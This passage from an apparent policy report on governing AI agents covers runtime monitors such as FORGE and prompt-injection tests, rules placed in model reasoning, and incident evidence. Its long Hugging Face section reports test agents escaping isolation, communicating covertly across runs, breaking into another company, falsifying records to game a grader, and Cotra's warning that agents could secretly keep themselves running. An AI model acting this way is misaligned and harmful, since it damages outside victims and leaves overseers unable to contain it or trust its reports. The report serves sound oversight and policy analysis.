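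This policy is crude, because once the agent has opened a customer record, a harmless question about a delivery date also scores 0.8. The paper combines the scores from several policies into the probability that an action breaks at least one of them, 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)⋯(1 − πₙ). Ten policies that each give 0.1 produce a combined score of about 0.65, which could block an email that none of them would block alone. The paper recommends running new policies in a mode that only flags violations before letting them block actions.

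Kurady and colleagues show that different sequences need different repairs. In one example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day, but it makes three purchases of $90, for a total of $270. The repair is a new check on the running total, which would also catch the invoice agent's two payments of £3,500. In another, an insurer must refer any customer with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The check runs when the file shows $210,000, and a later document raises the total to $285,000. The rule already exists, so the repair is only to run the check again at the end.

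Human checkpoints can fail in a similar way. In a third example, each step summarises the file for the next, and the reviewer sees only one of the five facts that mattered. A more careful reviewer wouldn't help, because the other four are no longer in the file. The fix is to keep the original documents and remake the decision from them. These examples are constructed, not real incidents, and most of the authors work at a company called RunCtrl.

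*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* reports no experiment and assumes that agents don't plan ways to evade the monitor. At least two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, whose product is the reference implementation. That product treats scores as measures of severity, so a score of 0.8 can't yet be read as an 80% chance of a violation.

Palumbo and colleagues did test policies of this kind, using FORGE, which records which earlier events could have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks an outgoing email if both an untrusted document and sensitive data could have influenced it. The researchers attached FORGE to existing agents without changing how the agents reason, so their results are also evidence about retrofitting.

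| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Email agent reading a document with planted instructions, 5 trials | Leaked secret data in all 5 | No leaks |
| Five agents researching drug safety, 15 trials | 40 unauthorised database queries | None |
| AgentDojo, a set of office and banking tasks: successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The first two tests are small, and the email agent used GPT-4.1-mini, an old and modest model, but the retrofit clearly worked. FORGE also ran with Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant, where it held back code until security scans had covered every recent edit. In the test in the last row, the agent completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks with the retrofit. A stricter policy cut completion to 33.2%.

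Agents may lose less of their ability to complete tasks when limits are built in from the start. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes CaMeL, which derives the agent's plan only from the user's trusted request and runs it in a restricted environment that tracks where each piece of data came from. CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks, but this figure comes from a separate evaluation, so it is only weak evidence of an advantage.

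A retrofitted monitor also covers only the channels connected to it. If an agent writes its own program and opens a network connection directly, FORGE will not detect the traffic. For this reason, *ActPlane* (2026) places enforcement in the operating system, beneath the agent and any programs it starts.

### Rules inside the model's reasoning

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite approach in *Think Before You Act*, placing governance inside the agent's reasoning instead of around it. They draw on psychology research which found that people follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them than when others merely enforce them. In their design, software adds the relevant rules to the model's prompt before each call. The rules have four layers, which cover all agents, one workflow, one agent, and temporary situations such as a supply disruption. The prompt instructs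 the model to state its intended action, check it against the rules, and then proceed, correct itself or escalate to a person.

The test used Flowr, a system of four agents that orders stock for supermarkets, and covered four scenarios, each run ten times with different wording each time.

| Scenario | Correct response | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 |
| Place a $45,000 order when orders over $10,000 need approval | Escalate | 9 of 10 |
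| Contact an unregistered supplier after a manipulative request | Switch to a registered supplier | 9 of 10 |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Escalate | 10 of 10 |

The model was right in 38 of 40 runs, and the extra reasoning took an average of 0.65 seconds per action. Bandara and colleagues stress that all 19 escalations were justified, but 20 runs called for escalation, and in the one it missed, the model did not send the $45,000 order to a person. They report that in both errors the model had the right rules but reasoned to the wrong decision. A line of ordinary code comparing the order with $10,000 would have caught that order every time. *From Alignment to Access Control* recommends such hard mechanisms wherever a policy is definite enough to allow them.

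Forty runs are too few to establish how reliable the method is. Even if the runs were independent, the result would be consistent with a true error rate between about 1% and 17%. The study covers a single workflow and does not test systematic attacks. It also does not compare the method with external enforcement, so its conclusion that governance in the reasoning produces more consistent compliance has no direct support. The study itself recommends adding a deterministic layer where an application needs certainty.

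However, the email agent that leaked data in all five trials had instructions not to. Using a separate model to check the agent can also be unreliable. When *ActPlane* used one to allow or block each tool call in 190 recorded runs, only 48.4% of its decisions were right. Some violations also depend on facts that the model cannot see, such as whether a document is restricted or a recipient is inactive (*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, 2026). More reasoning doesn't help in these cases unless the system supplies the missing facts.

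Reasoning is more useful for rules that need judgement, such as whether a supplier's explanation for a changed bank account is plausible. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a second model read the whole conversation, check each action that would change something and tell the agent which requirement is missing. *PolicyGuide* (2026) presents a related method and warns that it is a probabilistic aid and should not be the only control on high-stakes actions.

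Governance in the agents' reasoning can also be added after a system is built. Bandara and colleagues added their rules to Flowr when it already existed, and its operators can change the rules without redeploying the agents.

### Where an add-on is enough

Governance added later is enough if people can reverse the agent's actions. It can also be enough for a riskier agent if all its actions pass through a point that someone else controls and the firm has kept a full record from the start.

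| Agent | What can wait | What must exist before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Program that drafts payments | Most rules, including who reviews what | A log of drafts and approvals |
| Coding agent on a sealed machine | Rules about the code it writes | The seal |
| Invoice agent that pays | Better thresholds and rules about sequences | A basic spending cap, a log, a separate identity and a checkpoint for every payment |
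| Rented agent that shows the firm only its logs | Reviews of past work | Tight limits on access, since the firm cannot intercept an action |
| Agent that passes work to other firms' agents | Rules inside each firm | A shared way to show who authorised what |

The case for early design is strong for the last agent in the table, because every firm in the chain would have to agree to a later change. It is weak for the drafting program, where rules written after a few weeks of use may well be better than rules written before anyone had seen its mistakes.

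The invoice agent falls in between. The firm can change its threshold later, but if the product has no checkpoint and its maker won't add one, the firm has to rely on the bank's limits. The firm has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract.

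## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI had not meant the agents to reach the internet. It calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Unlike a firm that buys an agent, Hugging Face had no chance to bargain over the agents' controls.

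### From the first alarm to the disclosure

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

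In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the first messages between agents in separate training runs to May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity continued until it overloaded an internal service late on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of that service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its security evaluations on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response knew how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

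By 8 July agents had reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 units of its data-processing system and downloaded four private code repositories. Both containment and OpenAI's monitoring had failed. Hugging Face itself detected the attack and locked the agents out.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company had informed law enforcement and found no tampering with its public models. The attacking agents ran without safety filters, but commercial AI providers' filters blocked requests from Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The staff instead used a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

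OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a new alarm flagged activity in OpenAI's network. Responders investigating it found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and reported them to Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those logins because of the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. By then 23 days had passed since the June alarm and nine since the break-in began.

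OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported the same day that a customer of the cloud company Modal was among those affected, though Modal's own platform was not compromised. OpenAI's August report gave more detail about that case and about an account at another, unnamed service.

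### What the outside investigators could examine

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, responded to the disclosure by calling on developers to log serious agent misbehaviour systematically. METR also wants outside researchers to lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst incidents. Its May report on systems from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

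On 29 July OpenAI agreed to a narrower version. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated without permission, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

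The investigators and OpenAI differ over the agents' motive. OpenAI's report, published the same day, describes agents looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. The agents expected an automated grader to read the records of their work, but OpenAI was not using such a grader. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were all small trials, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

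Their access fell well short of what METR had asked for:

| METR's request for such investigations | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data | Nothing; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |
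| Judge the planned countermeasures | Nothing; also out of scope |

The investigators could not run the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The agreement set seven questions and covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the May messages, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators therefore did not assess the 27 June decision to let the test continue, although it fell within the agreed period.

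OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text. One such note marks missing details about how OpenAI had trained the research model. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth. They needed the model because no one could read so much material in six days. However, it had taken part in the incident, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

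A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the investigation's terms and called for the same access and editorial independence that US transport-accident investigators have. The criticism is fair, since OpenAI had a say in the questions, the dates and the final text. Even so, the investigators published findings awkward for the company, including the falsified records.

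### What OpenAI's report added and omitted

Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives had first described the May messages publicly at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The August report added a fuller chronology. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the alarm of 27 June and the decision that followed it.

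The report offers an explanation for the agents' behaviour. No model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were more likely to join in. Training had made the behaviour worse by sometimes rewarding agents for cheating or for probing systems outside their task. OpenAI also disclosed that on 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model had regained administrator access to part of its network.

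In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI left out the exact prompt and the examples of agents' messages that it had shown at Black Hat. Wijk and colleagues partly fill both gaps. They quote many messages and report that the instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision of 27 June. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents and concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

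OpenAI argues that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and that its product safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It bases these claims on its own tests, run when it already knew what to look for. An earlier alert might not have been enough, because staff received the June alarm and let the run continue. A new rule looks more useful. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

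### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Early news reports, such as *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), used the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in an interview for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, and the agent's way out was basically to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted "rogue" as a description of behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not of a model with malicious goals of its own. He said that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

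Woodward's comments appeared a day after OpenAI's first statement, and later evidence supports only part of them. Wijk and colleagues found no goal unrelated to the test. But the instructions excluded other methods, and the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and out of scope. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to describe as doing what they were asked. They may have done this because OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain settings.

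Cotra, writing in a personal capacity after the investigation, considers the incident a major warning and perhaps the last clear one. Half a year earlier, cheating typically involved a single agent that altered a test or opened a file it should not have seen. In this incident, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days and worked on falsifying the record of what they had done. Cotra argues that another escalation of that size could lead agents to keep themselves running secretly inside an AI company and to recruit later, more capable models. In August, Cotra thought that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep themselves running secretly in this way.

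This argument is weakest where it moves from fooling an automated grader, which the agents were trying to do, to hiding from a developer. Cotra agrees that the agents made little effort to hide from people, and the incident is not direct evidence that an agent would aim to. However, a technique for falsifying logs works the same way whoever reads them, so Cotra's warning is stronger about what agents can do than about what they are likely to want.

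People applying a governance framework can check whether an agent stayed within its authority without first settling what "rogue" means. These agents clearly exceeded their authority, whatever their motive.

### Who had to notice, notify and investigate

Before the attack reached Hugging Face, OpenAI was in the best position to notice it. The company had alarms and staff to respond to them, but it had not clearly settled which signals required a halt or who could order one. In its August plan, OpenAI promises to define both and to specify who coordinates notices to affected outsiders. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Stokel-Walker that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard. OpenAI had announced such monitoring only around the time of the disclosure.

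UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) reports that members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after that disclosure. The act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow or stop them, and would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene. Such a law might have helped in July if officials had known about the problem, but the staff who did know chose on 27 June not to stop the run.

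It is doubtful whether OpenAI had a legal duty to notify the authorities. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", and define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

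KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the California law as excluding this evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They wrote in July, before anyone had published evidence of falsified records. That evidence strengthens the case that the agents used deception, but a regulator would still have to show an increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet.

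Even if the law had applied, it might not have produced a faster or fuller account. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's voluntary disclosure, though counting from the June alarm would have moved it to 12 July, during the break-in. The report goes to a state office, not to the public or the victim, and needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved.

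As the victim, Hugging Face faced a different problem. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to notify others before it knows whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or a laboratory. A developer that suspects its agents have escaped could shorten that uncertainty by sharing what it knows before it is sure.

METR and Redwood's investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. Arnold and Llerena want public authorities to have the power to investigate serious incidents, because without it, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, which is weak evidence of how often they happen at other developers.

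A framework limited to deployed products would have missed most of this incident. The research model had no customers, and the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol ran without the public version's safeguards. As with other laboratory agents, a capability test would probably have covered these, but a reach test would have covered them only if someone had checked their isolation, because on paper they had no direct internet access. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws the same lesson and recommends governing how AI companies use their own models internally.

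Such rules could discourage useful testing. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that tests like OpenAI's had been normal for years. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose light, regular reports on unreleased models, with minimum standards for risk assessments so that a company cannot avoid reporting by testing less. After an incident, a developer could send a brief notice while it contains the damage and a full account later.

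## Whether agent governance is urgent

On 3 September 2026, six weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, the lead sponsors of advanced AI laws in three US states called recent agent behaviour a "warning shot". *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) refers to reports of agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

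The argument for acting now is roughly that agents are quickly becoming more capable and more widely used, that they have already done serious harm or probably will soon, that legislatures, regulators and courts will not respond in time once the harm is plain, and that acting early is less burdensome than acting late. The last claim matters more than it may seem to, because even a fast-growing danger is no reason to act today if acting next year would be no more burdensome and would prevent just as much harm.

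### How fast agents are improving

The best-known measure of agents' abilities is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. To find it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve. If people need time t for a task and the agent's horizon is h, the agent's chance of success is

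1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

People often misread a two-hour horizon, which refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they get right several times faster than people do, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that an agent can replace two hours of an employee's work, because the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the people who set the times had about as much background knowledge as a new hire.

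The time horizon of the leading models has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's latest update, published on 20 November, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

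METR's older set of tasks had become too easy. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Its estimates also depended on how it counted cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, METR got about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, about 71 if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. METR did not endorse any of these estimates.

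Outside checks suggest that the growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was probably less impressive than it looked, but this doesn't affect the recent growth, which happened at longer task lengths.

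METR has also studied whether AI is speeding up the development of AI. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind that estimate:

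| What METR measured or judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's combined benchmark score, against the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | Perhaps 80%, a guess |

METR sees two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later growth look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from increasing over the next year.

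Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that this was to avoid helping other developers. The estimate is still worth taking seriously, partly because METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped to investigate OpenAI's agents, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

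According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious at first, saying in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expects from future models rather than what it has observed from current ones.

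The best challenge to these measurements comes from work inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI on their own research tasks. The extrapolated horizon for 1 September is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google for an 80% chance of success. OpenAI's horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast.

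Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from another index rather than measured by METR, and it falls in a range where METR did not trust its own figures. Some of the companies' real tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But the gap is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it, and anyone who uses METR's chart to predict how well an invoice agent will do next year is likely to overestimate its performance.

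Agents' unreliability on longer tasks is a poor reason to worry less about them, though. An agent with access to a bank account is more dangerous if it gets one payment in five wrong than if it gets them all right. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that researchers including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two prominent sceptics of fast AI change, want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind. If ability grows faster than reliability, firms will be tempted to hand over work that agents can usually, but not always, do.

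### How fast people are using them

Figures on how many organisations use agents are much less reliable than figures on what agents can do. Surveys by companies that sell agents are weak evidence, because the sellers benefit if customers believe that everyone else has already started using them. A firm may also say it uses agents when it has only run one small trial.

Usage records are better evidence than managers' reports because they measure what agents did. Anthropic's study examined almost a million tool calls, but it covered only one developer's models and leaned heavily towards software engineering. It is good evidence that programmers use agents heavily, but is of little use for estimating how many accounts departments have an agent that can send money.

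In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly through the economy and that its transformative economic effects will take decades, because there is a gap between what models do on benchmarks and what organisations put to use. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide the path into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI in it. Individuals try the products, and people adapt what they do around them only later. A benchmark score measures the first stage and does not establish whether a product is useful.

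They have kept to this view. According to daily.dev's summary of their later guide for critics, they argue that people can get an AI tool instantly but still need a long time to make it part of their work. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests in METR's November update and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

If they are right, governments have more time than METR's chart suggests. But early adopters face risks immediately, even if most firms adopt agents slowly. A firm that gives an agent a payment tool can lose money the same day. The pace of diffusion also matters little for agents inside AI companies, which use their own models long before customers can. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached Hugging Face even though no firm had adopted them.

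The slow-diffusion argument also depends partly on governance. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, safety requirements are one of the things that slow the real-world use of AI. Forgoing those requirements because diffusion is slow would therefore remove part of the reason to expect slow diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its current task requires. They oppose policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would probably object to requiring a licence to build agents, but not to logging what agents do.

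### How much harm agents have done

METR keeps the fullest public list of agents' misbehaviour, which started with the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* defines an incident as a case in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR had counted 44 by June 2026, including cases in which agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra access rights or made up results.

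METR found 18 of the 44 incidents in its own tests. Another 21 come from the documents Anthropic publishes about its new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and believes most of the publicly reported incidents happened in real use. In 25 incidents, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

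The 44 incidents cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents occur. METR picked the most interesting cases from its tests, in which it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and it never counted how many tasks agents completed properly. Nearly half of the cases come from Anthropic, probably because Anthropic publishes more about its models' failures than other companies do. METR also warns that companies may have missed or not disclosed much worse incidents. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, did part of the severity grading, and seven of the incidents involved that model.

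The list also doesn't measure damage. METR scores how far an agent went beyond its task and how hard it tried to hide this. Sceptics rightly point out that the proven losses from agents acting on their own are small so far, and that ordinary software has caused far larger ones. Hugging Face lost private code and staff time, and the Wall Street Journal's vending agent lost about $1,000.

People who think agent governance is urgent reply that near misses count as evidence. METR's main finding was that the agents Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in early 2026 plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this as a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. The agents seemed far from able to keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

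METR was somewhat reassured that no agent in its list had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from a log, so routine monitoring could have caught every one. By July, however, OpenAI's agents were falsifying records of their own actions, and OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after a monitoring alarm.

Near misses show that agents sometimes exceed their authority and that the people in charge don't always stop them, but they don't show how likely a disaster is. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, although METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evidence therefore supports the claim that moderate harm, such as a large theft or a serious data leak, is likely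 before long, but there is much less evidence that a catastrophe is near.

### Whether institutions can respond in time

Governments have sometimes moved fast. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in October. Members of Congress introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Three states already had laws on advanced AI.

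Much existing law applies to agents, which counts against the claim that they operate in a legal vacuum. The UK's regulators hold that their current rules cover agents. A firm that sends a supplier's money to the wrong account still owes the supplier, so a new statute might add very little in the case of the invoice agent.

However, speed and reach aren't enough. Export controls can take a model off the market but cannot make a firm add a spending cap to its agent. Existing law mostly applies after someone has suffered harm and can show what happened, which is difficult if the agent left no usable record. State laws on advanced AI may not have required OpenAI to report the July incident. The institutions are least prepared for agents inside AI companies, where outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to disclose.

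Many of the people who work in those companies share this worry. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 of them published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). Staff of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral AI and Hugging Face also signed, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development*.

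The statement's signatories think AI companies are approaching the point where AI can automate AI research, and they warn of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately.

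The signatories therefore make a single request, that the US government "support an international effort" to develop those tools (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company and said it hoped to contribute to government-led work.

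The signatories describe a pressure that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but it gains by carrying on whatever the others do. A company can still pause briefly on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that the world may have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

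Critics suspect that the signatories want rules that would shut out their employers' competitors, or that they are advertising their own products. O'Callahan, who signed, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the signatories he knows are sincere, and he suspects that fear lies behind some of the criticism. Even if the signatories are sincere, the rules they support could still protect their employers from competition.

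The statement is about automated AI research, so it isn't evidence that firms need new rules for agents that pay invoices, but its reasoning also applies to those agents. The signatories distinguish between having a way to slow or stop the research and using it, and they want that ability in place first because it takes a long time to build.

### Acting early and acting late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, so many people and systems depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, email's designers could easily have added a check on senders, but they had little reason to expect forged invoices.

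Supporters of early rules tend to cite the half of the Collingridge dilemma about how hard a technology is to change once it is established, while opponents cite the half about how little is known of its effects early on. Collingridge concluded that decision-makers should prefer choices they can correct later. How much that helps depends on the possible consequences of each choice and how likely they are, as a hypothetical example shows.

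Suppose a regulator is considering a rule for agents that make payments. If it acts now, the rule has a 0.4 probability of being badly designed and wasting £10 million. If it waits a year, there is a probability p of a £50 million loss that the rule would have prevented.

Expected cost of acting now: 0.4 × 10 = 4

Expected cost of waiting: p × 50

Acting now is better when 50p is greater than 4, that is, when the probability of the loss, p, is above 0.08, or about one in twelve. The regulator can therefore have reason to act now even if it thinks the loss is unlikely.

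This sum quietly assumes that a year of waiting will reveal for certain whether the rule is bad. If waiting teaches the regulator nothing, it faces the same 0.4 chance of waste a year later and has run the risk of the loss for no benefit. The sum also assumes that the rule would prevent the whole loss. Without those assumptions, acting now is better when

p > (w × q × R) / (e × L)

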